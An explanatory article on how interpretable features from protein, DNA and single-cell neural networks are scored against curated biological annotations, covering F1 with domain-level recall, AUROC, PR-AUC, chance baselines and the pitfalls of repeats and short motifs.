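# Validating interpretable features against biological annotations

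## What learned features and biological annotations are

Biologists use neural networks trained on protein sequences, genomes and gene-expression measurements to predict protein shapes, the effects of mutations and gene activity. These networks store what they learn as long lists of unlabelled numbers, which interpretability researchers try to split into parts that a person can recognise. One widely used method, the sparse autoencoder, produces thousands of candidate parts, called features, from a single layer of a network. Biology offers an unusual way to check these features because curators have spent decades recording which protein residues hold a metal ion, which stretches of DNA carry a gene and which genes work in the same pathway. Researchers can compare where a feature is active with where these records, called annotations, place a known property.

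### What the models take in and predict

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and each position in the chain is called a residue. A protein language model takes in the chain as a string of letters, one per residue. Much of the work on protein features uses a model called ESM-2. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026) describes how it is trained. The procedure hides about 15% of the residues at random, and the network predicts them from the rest, without being given the protein's structure or function. But a position that binds a metal or sits in the core of the fold works with only certain amino acids, so the network predicts hidden residues better if its internal numbers, called activations, track such properties. At every layer, each residue has its own vector of activations, with 320 entries in the smallest version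 of ESM-2, which has six layers and 8 million parameters.

*Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) compares the two main kinds of DNA model. Sequence-to-function models take in a stretch of DNA and predict laboratory measurements along it, such as where regulatory proteins bind and how strongly genes are expressed. Genomic language models learn from the sequence alone, as protein language models do. This approach has worked less well for DNA than for proteins because evolution tends to preserve what a regulatory stretch does rather than its exact letters, so most of what the network learns to reconstruct is background. If a feature from a genomic language model matches an annotation poorly, the reason may be that the model never learned the relevant biology, rather than a flaw in the method that extracted the feature.

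Single-cell models take in a list of the genes active in one cell, with some measure of each gene's activity, and learn by predicting hidden entries. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) decomposed two such models, Geneformer and scGPT, into more than 107,000 features across 30 layers. The vectors in these models correspond to genes, so it is natural to compare the features with sets of genes.

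### Why single neurons mix meanings

The obvious place to look for meaning is the single neuron, one entry of the activation vector. This often fails. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 account of deep learning theory, gives the example of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026)

: a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

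The usual explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions if it represents each feature as a direction in activation space instead of giving each its own axis. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. Because these directions overlap slightly, an active feature makes its neighbours look slightly active too. This interference stays low as long as features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

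In their smallest experiment, Elhage and colleagues had a network represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active on most inputs, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They warned that it was unclear how far results from toy networks apply to real ones. Biological properties are sparse, though, since few of the residues in an organism's proteins bind a zinc ion or catalyze a reaction.

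In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) compared the neurons of ESM-2 with features learned by sparse autoencoders. In any one layer, at most 46 neurons clearly matched a concept from the protein database Swiss-Prot, and they covered 15 concepts. Up to 2,548 autoencoder features matched in a layer, and they covered 143 concepts. The raw counts exaggerate the difference because each layer has 320 neurons but 10,240 features. At most 14% of neurons and 25% of features in a layer matched a concept. The wider range of concepts is stronger evidence for the features, although it also partly reflects the larger number of candidates.

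### How a sparse autoencoder decomposes activations

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that takes in the activations of the first and rebuilds them from a few parts. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, from 2023, was among the works that brought the method to language models. Simon and Zou write the reconstruction of an activation vector **x** as

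$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **b** is a constant offset, **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and *f*ᵢ(**x**) is how strongly that feature is active on this input. Only these strengths change from input to input. An encoder computes them by multiplying **x** by a matrix of weights, adding a bias and setting negative results to zero.

Because *m* is larger than the number of dimensions, many combinations of directions would rebuild **x** equally well. Sparsity narrows the choice, and there are two usual ways to enforce it. The older one adds an L1 penalty, the sum of all the strengths, to the reconstruction error:

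$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(\mathbf{x})|$$

where **x̂** is the rebuilt vector and λ sets how much sparsity counts. The penalty has a side effect, in that it pushes every strength towards zero, including those of features that belong in the reconstruction. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest strengths for each input. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that TopK rebuilt activations better than an L1 autoencoder at the same sparsity. It also fixes the number of active features in advance, so a residue in a floppy tail gets as many as a residue in an active site.

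Dictionary sizes vary a good deal. Simon and Zou expanded the 320 dimensions of ESM-2 8M to 10,240 features, a factor of 32, with an L1 penalty. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology*, which introduced the newer protein model ESMC, includes dictionaries of about 16,000 features. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports 2,560 dimensions and 16,384 features for the 6-billion-parameter version, with exactly 64 features active at each residue. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on the language model GPT-4. Some features in a large dictionary are dead, meaning they never activate. In Gao and colleagues' tests, up to 90% of features were dead when no countermeasures were used, so a percentage of "labelled features" means little unless the reader knows whether the denominator includes dead features.

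Neither training objective refers to biology, or to meaning of any kind. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat good reconstruction and recovery of the true underlying structure as separate outcomes. They cite a synthetic experiment with 128 known features in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them at *k* = 20 but only 23.4% at *k* = 50. Two common faults are splitting, where several features share one concept, and absorption, where a specialised feature replaces a general one on some inputs and the general one doesn't activate. An inactive feature therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the information.

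### What the databases record

A reference annotation is a database record that assigns a residue, protein, gene or stretch of DNA to a concept. The main sources differ in what they describe and in how much detail.

| Source | What it annotates | Resolution | Who annotates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Prot | Active and binding sites, domains, modifications, function | Residues and whole proteins | UniProt's expert curators |
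| InterPro | Protein families, domains, sites | Stretches of residues | Software, using signatures that curators review |
| CATH | Structural domains, grouped by shape and ancestry | Domains | Software and curators |
| ELM | Short functional motifs in eukaryotic proteins | A few residues | Curators reading experimental papers |
| Gene Ontology | Molecular function, cellular location, biological process | Genes and their products | Consortium curators and software |
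| GENCODE | Human and mouse genes, transcripts, exons | Nucleotide coordinates | Curators and software |
| JASPAR | Sequence preferences of DNA-binding proteins | Short DNA motifs | Curators, from binding experiments |
| KEGG | Metabolic and signalling pathways | Sets of genes | KEGG's curators |
| Reactome | Reactions and pathways, mainly human | Sets of proteins | Curators with outside experts |

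Swiss-Prot is the usual choice for proteins because it marks individual residues and experts review it. It is also small, with 576,073 entries (Expasy, *UniProtKB/Swiss-Prot protein knowledgebase release 2026_04 statistics*, 2026). TrEMBL, the unreviewed part of the same knowledgebase, had 202.6 million in January (UniProt, 2026). Software annotates TrEMBL, partly by copying experimental findings to related proteins (Bateman, Martin and colleagues, *UniProt*, 2024).

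Researchers choose how many concepts to use. Simon and Zou drew 433 from Swiss-Prot. *RumiFold* (2026), which studies a language model trained to fold proteins, uses 562 residue-level concepts and 8,714 protein-level concepts. A protein-level concept can show that a feature is active in the right proteins, but not that it is active in the right place within them.

High-resolution labels can also look more certain than they are. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) used JASPAR binding sites on human chromosome 14 to give every nucleotide a yes-or-no label. But such sites are predicted from the DNA's resemblance to a motif, and the protein may not bind there in a living cell.

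The Gene Ontology attaches an evidence code to each annotation to show how it came about. The *Guide to GO evidence codes* sorts these codes into six categories: experiment, phylogenetic inference, computational analysis, author statement, curator statement and automatic annotation. IDA marks evidence from a direct assay, and IMP marks evidence from a mutant phenotype. ISS marks an inference from similarity of sequence or structure, and IBA marks a curator-reviewed inference from an ancestor in an evolutionary tree. IEA marks an automatic annotation that nobody has reviewed individually. Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues (2025) count 1,135,364 annotations with experimental support, from more than 185,000 publications, in *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*. Researchers can filter by code to test features against only the experimentally supported annotations, but this leaves them with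 far fewer annotations.

Expasy reports that 21.2% of Swiss-Prot entries have protein-level evidence and 66.9% are inferred from homology. These percentages describe the evidence that each protein exists, not how its function was determined.

### How to score a match

Suppose Swiss-Prot marks four residues in a 100-residue protein as binding zinc, and a feature is active on ten residues. The four zinc-binding residues rank first, second, fifth and tenth by activation strength. Most scores need a threshold above which the feature counts as "on", and in this example the threshold admits the top five residues.

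Precision is the share of "on" residues that carry the annotation, here 3/5 = 0.60. Recall is the share of annotated residues where the feature is on, 3/4 = 0.75. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

The F1 score stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a feature cannot score well by being active everywhere or on just one of the annotated residues. Accuracy would be useless here because most residues lack the annotation. If 4 of 100 residues have it, a feature that is never active still classifies 96 correctly, only one fewer than a feature that classifies 97 correctly.

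Two other scores do not require choosing a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen annotated residue has a higher activation than a randomly chosen unannotated one, with ties counting half. In the example, the feature orders 376 of the 4 × 96 = 384 such pairs correctly, giving an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.50 by chance. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, tracks precision as the threshold falls. It is often computed by averaging the precision at each annotated residue in the ranking, which here gives (1 + 1 + 3/5 + 4/10) / 4 = 0.75. Its chance level is the share of annotated residues, here 0.04. AUROC is much higher than PR-AUC because 360 of the 384 pairs include a residue where the feature is inactive, and these pairs are easy to order correctly.

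A score therefore can't be interpreted without its chance level. Setlur and colleagues reversed the comparison and predicted a feature's activity from the annotations. Features were active on about 1% of residues, so random guessing would give a PR-AUC of about 0.01. When the task was only to predict whether a feature was active anywhere on a protein, shuffled data gave a median F1 of about 0.5.

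### What a match could mean

Researchers who study language models have no comparable record. Dictionaries and grammatically annotated texts cover only a small part of what a language model's features respond to. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 classification datasets, on properties such as sentiment and the language of a text, but acknowledged that the test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. Written descriptions of features are also unreliable. Gao and colleagues describe a feature active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every "stop" still received a high automated score. Simon and Zou call the assessment of interpretability subjective for this reason, and consider protein annotations closer to the labelled board positions that other researchers have used with chess and Othello models. Unlike the description of a chess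 position, a protein record has gaps, so a missing annotation does not show that the property is absent.

Some features will match annotations by chance, because comparing 10,240 features with 433 concepts gives 4.4 million pairs in a single layer. A match too close to be chance may still reflect something correlated with the concept, such as a common amino acid or membership of one protein family. Even a feature that tracks the concept itself may not affect the model's predictions, and comparing features with a database doesn't test whether it does.

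## Scoring features against protein annotations

Several later studies of protein features borrow their scoring procedure from InterPLM, which Simon and Zou released as a preprint in 2024 and published in *Nature Methods* in 2025. The procedure turns each feature into on/off labels, compares them with Swiss-Prot's annotations and computes an F1 score. Some seemingly minor steps change the scores a good deal, so F1 scores from two studies may not be comparable even if both use Swiss-Prot. This account follows the preprint.

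### The InterPLM procedure

Simon and Zou randomly sampled 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins shorter than 1,024 residues and converted their annotations into a yes-or-no label for each concept at each residue. They also recorded which labelled residues belong together, so a kinase domain of 250 residues counts both as 250 residues and as one domain. They split the proteins evenly into a validation set and a test set, and kept only the 433 concepts with more than 10 separate domains or more than 1,500 residues in the validation set.

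A feature can only match concepts on the list, which includes active sites, binding sites, disulfide bonds, helices, modified residues, signal peptides, domains and short motifs. The list leaves out transmembrane segments, DNA-binding regions and Gene Ontology terms, although Swiss-Prot records all three. Even if a feature identified transmembrane segments perfectly, the list would have no specific concept for them.

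Features differ in how strongly they activate, so Simon and Zou rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1 by dividing it by its maximum over 50,000 proteins. They then labelled the feature "on" above each of five thresholds: 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. Each feature's scale therefore depends on a single extreme value. If a feature usually activates at a strength of 1 but reaches 10 on one odd residue, its usual activations become 0.1 after rescaling and exceed only the threshold of 0.

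For every feature, concept and threshold, precision counts residues in the usual way, but recall counts domains:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{annotated domains with at least one active residue}}{\text{all annotated domains}}$$

This mismatch is deliberate. F1 is still the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the threshold for each feature-concept pair is the one that gives the highest F1.

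With five thresholds for each feature-concept pair, one layer produces about 22 million scores, and some will be high by chance. Simon and Zou therefore chose pairs on the validation half and confirmed them on the test half. For each concept, they reported the test score of the feature with the highest validation score. They also counted the pairs that scored above 0.5 on both halves. This procedure filters out chance matches, but not matches that depend on similarities between related proteins, since those proteins can appear in both halves.

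The test score matters most for rare concepts, which can enter the list with as few as 11 domains. Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* that picking the best of many features can inflate scores for such concepts. The chosen feature's validation score is partly due to chance, because the feature was chosen for having the highest score.

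Simon and Zou also used Swiss-Prot to choose the dictionaries. They trained 20 autoencoders per layer and kept the one whose best features had the highest average score across 135 concepts, using a fifth of the validation set. Their results therefore describe dictionaries selected for agreement with Swiss-Prot, and a dictionary selected only for good reconstruction might agree with it less.

### Counting recall by domain

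The reason for counting domains is that features are often much narrower than annotations. One of Simon and Zou's features is active on two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. The test set held 45 of these proteins, and the feature was never active outside the annotated domain, so its precision was 1. But the domain is hundreds of residues long, and the feature found only 1.1% of its residues. With ordinary recall,

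$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.011}{1 + 0.011} \approx 0.02$$

A biologist would call this feature an excellent detector of tyrosine recombinases, yet its F1 is close to zero when recall is counted by residue. The feature finds two residues in every domain, so counting recall by domain raises both recall and F1 to 1.0. The two kinds of recall are the same for a concept that covers one residue at a time, such as most active sites.

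The adjustment loses information about coverage, because a feature that marks two residues of a domain gets the same recall as one that marks the whole domain. Setlur and colleagues describe four features in one layer of ESM-2 that all match the same domain, found in histidine kinases and the protein HSP90. The shared label doesn't show that each feature is active on a different part of the domain.

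Counting by domain also makes it easier to score well by chance. Suppose a concept covers a fraction *p* of all residues, and a feature is on at random. About a fraction *p* of its active residues will carry the annotation, so its precision is *p*. If it is on densely enough to hit every annotated stretch at least once, its recall is 1, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times p \times 1}{p + 1} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

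This exceeds 0.5 when 4*p* > 1 + *p*, that is, when *p* > 1/3. A feature that carries no information about such a concept can pass the usual threshold for a match.

The longer the stretches, the less dense the activity must be. A feature that is active at a random fraction *q* of residues hits a stretch of *L* residues with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*L*. At *q* = 1%, it hits 95% of 300-residue stretches but only 10% of 10-residue stretches.

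Helices are an example of this effect. In a study of the structure predictor Boltz-1, Jedryszek and colleagues found that 36% of the residues Swiss-Prot leaves unannotated lie in helices. The table shows the expected scores of a feature that activates at random, assuming *p* = 0.36 and helices of 10 residues.

| Share of residues where the feature is on | Recall by helix | F1, recall by helix | F1, recall by residue |
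|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| 20% | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

A feature that is always on scores 0.53 under either definition. A feature that is on at just a fifth of residues can also pass 0.5, but only when recall is measured by helix.

Few Swiss-Prot concepts are broad enough for random activity to score well. For example, only 45 of the 25,000 test proteins are tyrosine recombinases, so *p* is below 0.2% and random activity scores close to zero. Simon and Zou also found no Swiss-Prot matches after shuffling the weights of ESM-2, so random activity probably explains few of their matches. It is a greater risk for secondary structure and disordered regions, and for any test restricted to proteins that contain the concept. A domain may cover half of the residues in those proteins, in which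 case dense random activity would score 0.67.

By the same formula, a feature with a recall of 1 scores above 0.5 if its precision is just above one third, so nearly two out of three residues where it is active can lie outside the concept. Simon and Zou describe three features that match the barrel of TonB-dependent receptors, proteins that import nutrients through the outer membrane of bacteria. One scores 0.998 and detects these receptors specifically. The other two score 0.793 and 0.611 and are active on barrel-shaped proteins more generally. If their recall was 1, their precisions were about 0.66 and 0.44. All three count as matches, but the receptor's name is an accurate label only for the first.

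Other studies use the same name for the score but define it differently. *ProtSAE* (2025) cites Simon and Zou for its use of F1 but uses ordinary recall, and it searches eight thresholds, most of them at 0.25 or below. The tyrosine recombinase feature would score 0.02 by that definition. If a validation reports both kinds of recall, along with 2*p*/(1 + *p*) for each concept, readers can see how much of a score comes from the adjustment and what a feature could score by chance.

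### Features labelled, concepts covered and quality of match

InterPLM's best-known result is a count of up to 2,548 matching features in a layer, but it is not entirely clear what was counted. Simon and Zou describe the count in one place as features that match any concept and in another as feature-concept pairs, where a feature that matches two concepts counts twice. This might explain why 2,548 would be a quarter of the 10,240 features, although they also write that Swiss-Prot concepts label less than 20% of features across layers. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, gives a different figure for ESM-2, 2,309 features. Anyone who quotes a count should name the version of the study and the layer. A public review of the preprint on PREreview noted that more features seemed to pass the threshold in layer 5 than in layer 4, which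 supplied most of the examples.

Studies often use such counts to show that a dictionary is interpretable, but three different quantities are involved. Let *F*(*i*, *c*) be the F1 score of feature *i* for concept *c*, in a dictionary of *m* features tested against *C* concepts:

$$\text{share of features labelled} = \frac{1}{m}\,\#\{\,i : \max_c F(i,c) > 0.5\,\}$$

$$\text{share of concepts covered} = \frac{1}{C}\,\#\{\,c : \max_i F(i,c) > 0.5\,\}$$

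$$\text{mean quality of best match} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c \max_i F(i,c)$$

These measures can change independently. A dictionary in which 1,000 features all detect kinases has many labelled features but covers only one concept. Adding features to a dictionary can't reduce coverage or the quality of the best match on a given set of proteins, because every old feature is still available, but it can easily reduce the share of features that are labelled.

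*RumiFold* compares two dictionaries, and the one with the larger share of labelled features has the lower coverage. One was trained on the output of the protein model ESMC, and the other on RumiFold's own internal values, which RumiFold computes from that output. In the ESMC dictionary, 21.3% of features were labelled, against 13.7% in the RumiFold dictionary. But the ESMC dictionary covered only 37 of 179 domain and motif concepts, against 64 for the RumiFold dictionary, and 7 of 69 active-site concepts, against 19. Most of its labelled features detected protein families. Someone looking for a feature that marks a particular active site would do better with the RumiFold dictionary.

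Coverage is also distorted because concepts overlap. Swiss-Prot numbers repeated domains within a protein, and Simon and Zou's matched concepts include both "LIM zinc-binding 1" and "LIM zinc-binding 2". If a feature detects every LIM domain in proteins that have two of them, half of its active residues carry each label, so for each label it has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The feature therefore covers both concepts even though it cannot tell them apart. With three copies per protein, its precision would fall to one third and its F1 to exactly 0.5, which is too low to count as covering any of the concepts.

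The quality of the best match depends heavily on the kind of concept. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, picked the best feature for each of 35 concepts in each of 21 layers of Boltz-1. The mean F1 was 0.84 for amino acid identity, 0.67 for secondary structure and 0.21 for functional annotations from Swiss-Prot. Including the 20 amino acids in a benchmark will therefore raise its average a lot, even though a feature that detects cysteine shows little about what the model has learned beyond its input.

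The cut-off for a match also varies. In a separate test without amino acid identities, Jedryszek and Crook counted a feature as interpretable if its best F1 was more than 0.05 above the score with shuffled labels. This cut-off is reasonable for finding features worth a closer look, but the resulting share of interpretable features is hardly comparable to one based on F1 above 0.5.

### Choosing between F1, PR-AUC and AUROC

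F1 measures how well a feature works as a detector at a set threshold, accounting for both the share of domains it finds and its false alarms. It suits yes-or-no annotations. PR-AUC and AUROC measure how well a score ranks residues. Setlur and colleagues used F1 for yes-or-no annotations, such as whether a residue lies in an InterPro domain, and PR-AUC for graded ones, such as how closely a stretch of sequence resembles a motif.

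The two ranking scores differ in how they respond to rare concepts. If a concept has *r* unannotated residues for every annotated one, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{recall} + r \times \text{false positive rate}}$$

A feature that is on at 80% of annotated residues and 1% of the others has a precision of 0.99 when the two groups are equal in size, 0.44 when there are 100 unannotated residues for each annotated one (*r* = 100), and 0.14 when *r* is 500. If the feature is either on or off, with no values in between, its AUROC is the average of its sensitivity (0.80) and specificity (0.99), or about 0.90, in all three cases. *Sequence-based protein-protein interaction prediction and its applications in drug discovery* (2025) recommends precision, recall and the scores built on them when true cases are rare and the main aim is to find them without too many false alarms,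 which is true of most residue-level concepts.

However, PR-AUC values for different concepts are not on a common scale. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a medical study of a rare heart condition, makes the same point about datasets with different rates of disease. A perfect ranking scores 1.0 however rare the condition is, but an imperfect one scores lower as the condition gets rarer. A PR-AUC of 0.3 is 300 times the chance level for a concept that covers 0.1% of residues, but worse than chance for helices, which cover 36%. AUROC is better for comparing concepts of very different frequency, as long as the report also gives precision at a usable threshold.

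AUROC and PR-AUC still give low scores to features that activate on only a small part of a domain, which is the problem recall by domain was meant to solve. The tyrosine recombinase feature is inactive on about 99% of the domain's residues, so those residues tie with all the residues outside the domain. Its AUROC is about 0.51, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, and its PR-AUC is close to zero. A threshold-free score for narrow features has to rank whole domains instead, for example by the highest activation within each one.

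A statistically significant association between a feature and an annotation can still be weak. Setlur and colleagues tested whether the shape of the protein backbone around a residue predicts where each feature is active. In layer 4 of ESM-2 8M, 93% of features passed a significance test after correction for multiple testing. But among the features that passed, 82% had a PR-AUC below 0.3 on held-out proteins, and only 6% had one above 0.6. With thousands of residues per feature, even a weak association is easy to detect. They therefore focused on features with a PR-AUC above 0.3.

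### Scoring residues or whole proteins

Some properties belong to a protein as a whole, so they have no residue-level labels. *VFUSE* (2026) looked for features linked to virulence, the ability of a microbe to cause disease. It averaged each feature's activation over the protein and computed the AUROC of that average against the virulence label, correcting for multiple testing across all 12,288 features.

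Averaging a feature's activation over all residues in a protein favours features that are active over long stretches. A feature with an activation of 1 at two residues and 0 elsewhere has a mean of 0.02 in a protein of 100 residues and 0.002 in a protein of 1,000, so length alone can change the ranking. Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, but a feature has more chances to reach a high value by accident in a longer protein. It makes sense to check whether a protein-level result holds among proteins of similar length.

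The F1 expected by chance is also higher for whole proteins than for residues. A feature that is active on 1% of residues may be active somewhere in a third of the proteins tested. Predicting "active" for every protein then gives an F1 of 0.5, by the same formula as before. A protein-level F1 of 0.6 can therefore be weaker evidence than a residue-level F1 of 0.3.

Protein-level scores can miss differences that residue-level scores show. Setlur and colleagues compared features with InterPro annotations both ways. Protein by protein, about 56% of layer 2 features had a significant match, and the share was almost the same in layers 4 and 6. Residue by residue, the share rose from 42% in layer 2 to 61% in layer 4 and 68% in layer 6, which means the deeper layers had more features whose activity lined up with the annotated stretch.

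A single total for both kinds of concept does not show how rare site-specific features are. *RumiFold* reported that 13.7% of its features were labelled, but most of these detected a protein family or domain and were active on a few residues of each member. About one in a hundred was specific to a kind of residue. The best of these marked histidines that bind ubiquinone, a molecule that carries electrons in respiration, with an F1 of 0.96. Others marked cysteines in disulfide bonds (0.75) and cysteines that hold iron–sulfur clusters (0.64).

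### Larger models and nested dictionaries

InterPLM used the smallest ESM-2 model, and the review on PREreview includes a question about why. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) applied the same scoring method to ESM2-3B, which has 3 billion parameters and supplies the representations for the structure predictor ESMFold.

They also tried a different kind of dictionary, the Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls. It arranges the features in nested groups, so that the smallest group is part of the next, and so on up to the full dictionary. Each group has to rebuild the activations without help from the features outside it, and the training objective adds up the errors:

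$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(m)}\|_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here **x̂**^(*m*) is the reconstruction from the first *m* features, *M* is the set of group sizes, and the last term discourages dead features. A small group can reconstruct the input well only if its features are broadly useful, which should leave the finer details to features added later. Parsan and colleagues expected this approach to suit proteins, which have structure at many scales, from single residues to whole domains.

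They trained Matryoshka and TopK dictionaries of 20,480 features on ESM2-3B and on ESM-2 8M, and scored them on 476 concepts over about 31 million residues. The table shows how many concepts had at least one feature with an F1 above 0.5. The bottom row also includes some smaller categories.

| Type of concept | Concepts tested | 3B Matryoshka | 3B TopK | 8M Matryoshka | 8M TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
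| Domains | 256 | 193 | 195 | 50 | 72 |
| Regions | 55 | 19 | 20 | 10 | 13 |
| Motifs | 37 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Zinc fingers | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Targeting peptides | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| All | 476 | 233 (48.9%) | 233 (48.9%) | 72 (15.1%) | 95 (20.0%) |

Model size mattered far more than the type of dictionary. For about 400 concepts, the larger model's best match scored higher, by 0.25 on average, and the median best F1 rose from below 0.1 on the smaller model to around 0.4 on the larger one. The nested design did not cover more concepts on the larger model, and it covered fewer on the smaller one. It may still organise features more usefully, but this score does not measure that.

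Domains account for nearly 90% of the additional concepts that the larger model covered. Short motifs remained hard, with at most 6 of 37 covered. Part of the difference may come from the scoring. A feature needs only one active residue to find a long domain, and it can be active on many more without losing precision. A motif has only a few residues, and a feature centred just beside it scores zero. There are also few motifs to test against. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that curators had recorded about 350 in the ELM database by 2025.

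The comparison probably overstates the effect of model size. With a dictionary for the same 8M model, Simon and Zou covered 143 of 433 concepts (33%), while Parsan and colleagues covered 15% to 20%. The lists of concepts differ somewhat, but the dictionaries are a more likely reason for the difference. Simon and Zou picked theirs from 20 candidates per layer for its agreement with Swiss-Prot. Parsan and colleagues used the same settings for both models, with about 100 features active per residue. That is sparse for ESM2-3B, whose activation vectors have 2,560 entries, but much less so for the 8M model, whose vectors have 320. A dictionary tuned to the smaller model would have narrowed the gap, though 33% is still well below 49%.

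Counting feature-concept pairs instead of distinct concepts would have hidden almost all of the larger model's advantage. The 3B Matryoshka dictionary produced 2,677 pairs above 0.5, barely more than the 2,548 that Simon and Zou reported for a single layer of the 8M model. But the 3B dictionary's pairs covered 233 concepts, compared with 143 for the 8M layer.

Parsan and colleagues tested only the 8M and 3B models, so we cannot tell from their results where between the two the improvement occurs, or whether coverage peaks at an intermediate size. A peak is plausible, because the reviewers on PREreview pointed to evidence that ESM-2 gets better at other tasks up to about 150 million parameters and then gets worse.

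## Scoring features against genome annotations

Genome annotations mark where elements such as exons start and end on a chromosome. Researchers can score features against them much as they do for proteins, using bases instead of residues and annotated elements instead of domains. But DNA has two strands and many repeats, and chromosomes are so long that short patterns occur thousands of times by chance.

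### Bases, strands and repeats

Some DNA models can locate features at a finer resolution than others. Arc Institute's Evo 2 and HyenaDNA have an activation vector for each base. Nucleotide Transformer splits DNA into blocks of six bases, so its features can only switch on or off at the edge of a block. A six-base motif straddles two blocks in five of its six possible alignments. A feature that is active on both blocks then covers 12 bases, so its precision per base is 0.5 even though it covers the whole motif.

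Evo 2 and HyenaDNA process sequences from left to right, which limits recall per base in a different way. A feature that needs the first four bases of a six-base motif to recognise it can be active on only the last three, so its recall per base is at most 0.5. Counting recall by site avoids this penalty.

The two strands of DNA carry complementary letters in opposite directions, so a site that reads GATA on one strand reads TATC on the other. A protein can bind in either orientation, but the model receives only one strand. Suppose half of the sites face each way. A feature that activates only on GATA has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67 if the labels combine both orientations. A feature that activates on both orientations also has an F1 of 0.67 if each orientation has its own label, because its precision against either label is 0.5 and its recall is 1. A validation report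 should therefore state whether its labels combine the orientations or separate them.

Repeats can make a feature look as if it detects something else. The human genome contains more than a million copies of the Alu element, each about 300 bases long, and a feature that detects Alu elements will match any motif that occurs inside them. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* (Kalra, Paulin and Sedlazeck, 2026) describes an Evo 2 feature that responds to deleted Alu copies. Of the deletions that activated it, 98.7% overlapped an Alu element annotated by the program RepeatMasker. But the variants that activated the feature had a median length of 319 bases, and many human deletions of about that length are Alu copies. The 98.7% should therefore be compared with the share of all deletions of similar length that overlap an Alu element.

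### Why short motifs match by chance

GATA1 is a transcription factor, a protein that binds DNA and regulates genes. Its motif is only about six bases long and varies from site to site, as Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, note. A common way to write it is A or T, then GATA, then A or G. If all four bases are equally frequent, the probability of a match starting at a given position is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^4 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{1024}$$

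Human chromosome 14 has about 90 million sequenced bases, and the motif can lie on either strand, so we would expect about 176,000 matches by chance (2 × 90,000,000 / 1024). Human DNA is about 59% A and T, which would raise the estimate to roughly 280,000, but the simpler figure is enough here.

GATA1 binds at few of these matches. Zhou and colleagues' benchmark has 10,404 sequences from across the genome with an experimentally supported GATA1 site. Chromosome 14 makes up about 3% of the genome, so its share would be around 300. Suppose the true number is 1,000, to allow for sites the experiments missed, and that all of them contain the motif. The table shows how two ideal features would score, counting by site.

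| Feature is active on | Scored against all 176,000 motif matches | Scored against the 1,000 bound sites |
|---|---|---|
| Every motif match | Precision 1, recall 1, F1 1 | Precision 0.006, recall 1, F1 0.01 |
| Bound sites only | Precision 1, recall 0.006, F1 0.01 | Precision 1, recall 1, F1 1 |

When the reference sites are predicted by motif matching, a feature that detects a six-letter string gets a perfect score, while one that detects where the protein actually binds scores close to zero. A high F1 against these predicted sites is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned about binding.

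Longer motifs have fewer chance matches. If a motif carries *I* bits of information, counting two bits for a fixed base and one for a choice between two, the expected number of matches in *N* bases is

$$\frac{2N}{2^I}$$

The GATA1 motif contains 10 bits of information. A motif would need about 17.5 bits, or roughly nine fixed bases, to reduce chance matches on chromosome 14 to 1,000. Even then, about half of all matches would be non-functional.

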